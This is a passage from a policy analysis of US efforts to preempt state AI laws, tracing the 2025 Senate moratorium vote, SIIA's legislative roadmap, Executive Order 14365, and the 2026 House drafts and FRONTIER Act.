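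Supporters replied that the pause would give Congress time. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, called this time "crucial" for developing a national approach. The National Retail Federation conceded there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but wanted enforcement to stop while Congress set standards.

This was a poor justification for a ten-year pause. The provision set no deadline for Congress to write federal rules, and the pause would have continued even if Congress had written none. The Chamber hinted at that outcome in its letter when it asked for time to adopt regulations "as necessary". The Consumer Technology Association's own precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 as a three-year moratorium on certain taxes. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

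The supporters did have a point about Congress, because the history of privacy law shows that leaving states free to act does not reliably push it to legislate either. A pause that began only when federal rules took effect would have answered the child-safety groups' main complaint, but it would have been preemption of the kind SIIA proposed in 2023.

### The compromise and the vote

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz agreed to changes with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act on voice cloning. They cut the pause to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. These laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

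That condition threatened to cancel the exemptions. In a later commentary on the moratorium, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. They acknowledged that a court might apply the test only to the last item on the list, common law. But a comma separated the test from that item, which suggested that the test applied to the whole list, and common law of general scope was the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new wording more favorably, as simply naming some generally applicable laws that would be exempt.

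Even if R Street was right about the senators' intent, companies would have had good reason to test the wording in court. Bullock and Arnold had already concluded that private parties could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing a law covered by the pause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell predicted that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law was not an undue burden, which would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies.

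TechNet, an association of technology executives, praised the deal as a pause on "state AI model development legislation". That description was too narrow, because the deal also covered automated decision systems, and so the use of AI as well as its development. The deal's exemptions touched on children's online safety, where SIIA was seeking preemption. In June, SIIA asked the governors of Vermont and Louisiana to veto bills on the subject, and it discussed federal "preemptive kids' protections" with House staff.

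The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that the burden test quickly drew objections, and Blackburn's office confirmed that the agreement was off. On Monday night, Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision, and she later cited "problems with the language". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an overnight session on the budget bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against removal. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

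*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a ten-year federal moratorium. That is a reasonable description of what happened to the moratorium, although the Senate deleted Cruz's grant condition rather than the House's section 43201(c), as Hung mistakenly states. The vote count is much weaker evidence of senators' views on preemption. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision, although he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had continued to support it. After she withdrew, other senators who liked the idea had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to fail.

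The senators also did not vote on whether federal AI standards should override state law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on "a new federal framework". Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep pursuing preemption. Still, the vote is not evidence that most senators supported preemption. Cruz's claim about easy passage was a sponsor's guess, and many Republican governors had opposed him.

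ACT | The App Association said it was "disappointed by the Senate's retreat". SIIA's newsletters for June and July 2025 contain no statement on the vote.

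## What SIIA wants Congress to enact, and the federal efforts since July 2025

In the months after the Senate deleted the moratorium, SIIA described the federal law it wanted instead, in Lekas's October 2025 essay on SB 53 and again in its *Federal AI Legislative Roadmap* of December 9, 2025. The law would set disclosure, testing and governance requirements for frontier developers, with CAISI as the central federal body, and would expressly preempt state law on frontier development. States would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate matters such as their own government's use of AI.

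### How SIIA would divide the powers

This plan asks for less preemption and more regulation than SIIA's *Summary of Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (2023), which called for federal law to displace state oversight of AI in general. SIIA had also opposed regulating general-purpose systems at the development stage, but California had since done so, and SIIA could no longer hope to avoid such rules entirely. Federal duties would also give the preemption clause a firmer constitutional basis than the moratorium had.

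The plan would bar states from setting stricter rules for frontier development than federal law does. It would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, at least where they govern how companies build and test models. Whether this left the public worse off would depend on how strict Congress made the federal duties.

The plan is much less clear about private companies that use AI. For example, an employer in Denver might screen job applicants with software built on another company's model. Starting in January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will require the employer to tell applicants about the software and explain a rejection. The employer is not developing a frontier model, so this duty falls outside the field that SIIA would preempt. But the act is not a law of general applicability either, because it singles out automated decision-making, and the employer is not part of the state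 government.

The Colorado act would survive if Congress preempted only the field SIIA names, but not if states kept only the powers SIIA names. The first reading of SIIA's proposal is more natural, because state law normally stands unless Congress displaces it. It would also leave SIIA's publishers exposed to differing state laws, and they have more to fear from fifty versions of Colorado's act than of SB 53.

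Development and deployment also overlap. Suppose a state requires companies to keep their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. One company might comply by adding a filter to its app and another by retraining its model. The second company could argue that the law regulates development, even though it looks like a rule about a product.

Laws of general applicability raise a similar difficulty. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. If a state could win such a case under an ordinary consumer statute, a court might order a company to change how it trains its models, and the state would have regulated frontier development without passing a law about it. If Congress barred such suits, the exemption for general laws would protect much less than it seems to. Congress would have to choose between these outcomes in any bill based on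 SIIA's division.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption first tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress reliably passes it. According to the Center for American Progress, news reports on November 17, 2025 said House Republican leaders were actively considering adding preemption to the bill. But the act that Congress passed in December left state AI laws alone. Its AI provisions dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes.

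SIIA's November 2025 newsletter does not mention the defense bill, but that is not evidence of SIIA's position on it. SIIA was arguing for preemption elsewhere. On December 2, Lekas testified to a House subcommittee about 19 children's online safety bills, and SIIA reported that he "spoke to the importance of preemption." The Roadmap came out a week later.

Two days after SIIA published the Roadmap, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one put pressure on states through federal agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order's two main threats. A Justice Department task force would challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws would lose access to BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks.

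The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to identify onerous state laws. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies change their models' outputs. The theory is that a state that forces a company to alter its model's truthful answers is forcing it to deceive its customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws.

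Most of this work did not appear on time. The March deadline passed without the Commerce and FTC documents, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, complained in June that both were still missing. Commerce's delay also held up the FCC, which had ninety days to act after Commerce released its evaluation.

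MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money still influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in their 2026 session, but that state AI legislation as a whole kept growing, with sponsors in both parties. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA asked him to veto it, saying it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment".

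SIIA responded to the order by saying that durable preemption must come from Congress. It was right about the law, because a later president can revoke the order and the task force can use only existing legal arguments. One of these, that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, has looked weak since the Supreme Court's decision in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. The FTC's theory is more inventive, but a policy statement does not bind judges, and few of the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act involve changing a model's answers.

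### The White House framework

The order also directed White House officials to recommend legislation for a uniform federal framework, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. It told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI. SIIA's plan also exempts laws on state governments' own use of AI.

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* lists seven objectives in them, including child protection, intellectual property, workforce development, and the preemption of state AI laws. The recommendations call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, like SIIA's 2023 blueprint, propose no new federal AI regulator.

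SIIA praised the framework for preempting state laws, although the framework's recommendations cannot do so until Congress acts on them. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was warier, welcoming the sense of urgency but adding that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

The White House framework and SIIA's Roadmap would both replace state rules with national ones, but the Roadmap lists duties for frontier developers, while the framework mostly stresses keeping the burden light. The lighter the federal standard, the closer preemption comes to a moratorium, because companies would escape state duties and take on few federal ones. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium had objected to that same result.

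Around the same time, Senator Blackburn released a summary of a bill to write the executive order into law and create a single federal rulebook for AI. The moratorium had failed the year before because she withdrew her support. Her bill is good evidence that at least one of the 99 senators who voted to delete the moratorium objected to its terms, not to preemption itself.

### The Great American AI Act

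On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

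The draft therefore combined a moratorium's time limit with the federal rules that the 2025 moratorium lacked. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republican backers, used SIIA's usual language when she warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". In a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), she said the bill would set a national standard for how companies develop models "while preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". Another backer, Scott Franklin, reported that he had begun securing extra money for CAISI through the annual spending bills. The money would strengthen the body at the center of SIIA's plan whether or not Congress preempts state laws.

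Of these efforts, the draft is the closest in subject matter to what SIIA proposed, because it replaces state law on development with federal duties. The main difference is that states could legislate again after three years unless Congress extended the ban, so companies could not count on a single set of rules for long. But the deadline would also force Congress to revisit the rules for a fast-changing technology, which may be what Houchin meant when she said the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged".

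SIIA's statement on the draft lists the parts it supports but does not mention preemption, even though SIIA had praised the White House framework for preemption less than three months earlier. SIIA may have thought three years too short, or it may have wanted to praise the less controversial parts of a bill still open for comment. Because the statement does not explain the omission, SIIA should not be counted as either a supporter or an opponent of the three-year clause.

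Labor unions and consumer advocates immediately opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline overstates the draft's effect if it refers to ordinary consumer law, which does not target the development of AI models. It is more accurate for a state law that protects consumers by requiring developers to test their models.

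A safety group complained instead that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stricter federal duties might satisfy that group even if the preemption clause stayed, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks states should be free to go further.

The table below shows how three proposals would affect four kinds of state law. It is an interpretation of the proposals' wording, and no court has ruled on any of them. SIIA's column is based on a policy outline. The last column is based on the draft's phrase about laws "targeting the development of AI models" and on its sponsors' descriptions of the draft.

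| State law | House moratorium (2025) | SIIA's division (2025) | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unenforceable for ten years | Preempted, with federal duties in its place | Unenforceable for three years, with federal duties in its place |
| Colorado's AI Act, as rewritten in 2026 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unclear; survives if Congress preempts only frontier development | Mostly survives; developers could challenge the duty to supply documentation |
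| Chatbot safety law, such as California's SB 243 | Unenforceable for ten years, except for any criminal penalties | Unclear; rules on the product probably survive, but not rules on training a frontier model | Probably survives unless it dictates how companies train models |
| General consumer protection law | Enforceable if it treats AI like comparable systems | Survives | Survives |

The House moratorium would have freed the Denver employer from Colorado's rules for a decade, whereas the June draft would probably leave them in force. The draft therefore offers very little to companies that use AI without developing it, which include many of SIIA's members. Its narrower reach probably also helps explain why three Democrats could put their names to it.

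### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress still has not preempted state AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a shorter bill that Obernolte and Trahan drew from their June draft and introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six members as sponsors. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements, which include independent audits and incident reports, vary with the developer's size. In their summary, the sponsors promised uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

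As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Courts could read "new" to mean obligations that states adopt after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force and preempt only later laws. They could also read it to mean obligations beyond those in the bill, which could preempt parts of the existing laws too. Under either reading, states could not pass later laws in those areas that go beyond the bill's requirements.

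On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text had not appeared ten days later, and the bill's effect will depend largely on how it defines "more protective". For example, New York requires an incident report within 72 hours. If the federal deadline were longer but the federal report had to contain more information, lawyers could argue over which rule protects the public better.

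A federal floor would do little about the duplication that Lekas described. The developer in the earlier example, which discovers a critical safety incident in March 2027 and must report it to both California and New York, might also have to report it to Washington. The two states could prevent this by accepting the federal report, as their laws already allow, but they would not have to, and a third state with a stricter law could refuse.

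Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws, making the federal rules closer to a ceiling. In return, AI companies would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and the federal government could block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That would be a large concession from an industry that began by asking for light federal rules. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act lets a state block a release merely because it judges the model unsafe.

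Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). This probably makes a floor more likely than a ceiling, or at least means industry would have to offer more to get a ceiling. A ceiling is still possible, since Democrats have sponsored both of Obernolte's proposals.

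CCIA will support that argument with a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also mostly a forecast of economic growth, so it does not fill the gap in the evidence on what duplicate state rules cost companies.

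SIIA has no known public position on the FRONTIER Act's move to a federal floor. Its argument about duplicate regulators would count against a floor, but it also praised parts of the June draft without mentioning preemption, so it might value a federal standard for other reasons. Meanwhile, SIIA has turned to local rules, leading a coalition letter for a New York City Council hearing on AI legislation. CCIA published the letter on October 5, 2026 as *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*.
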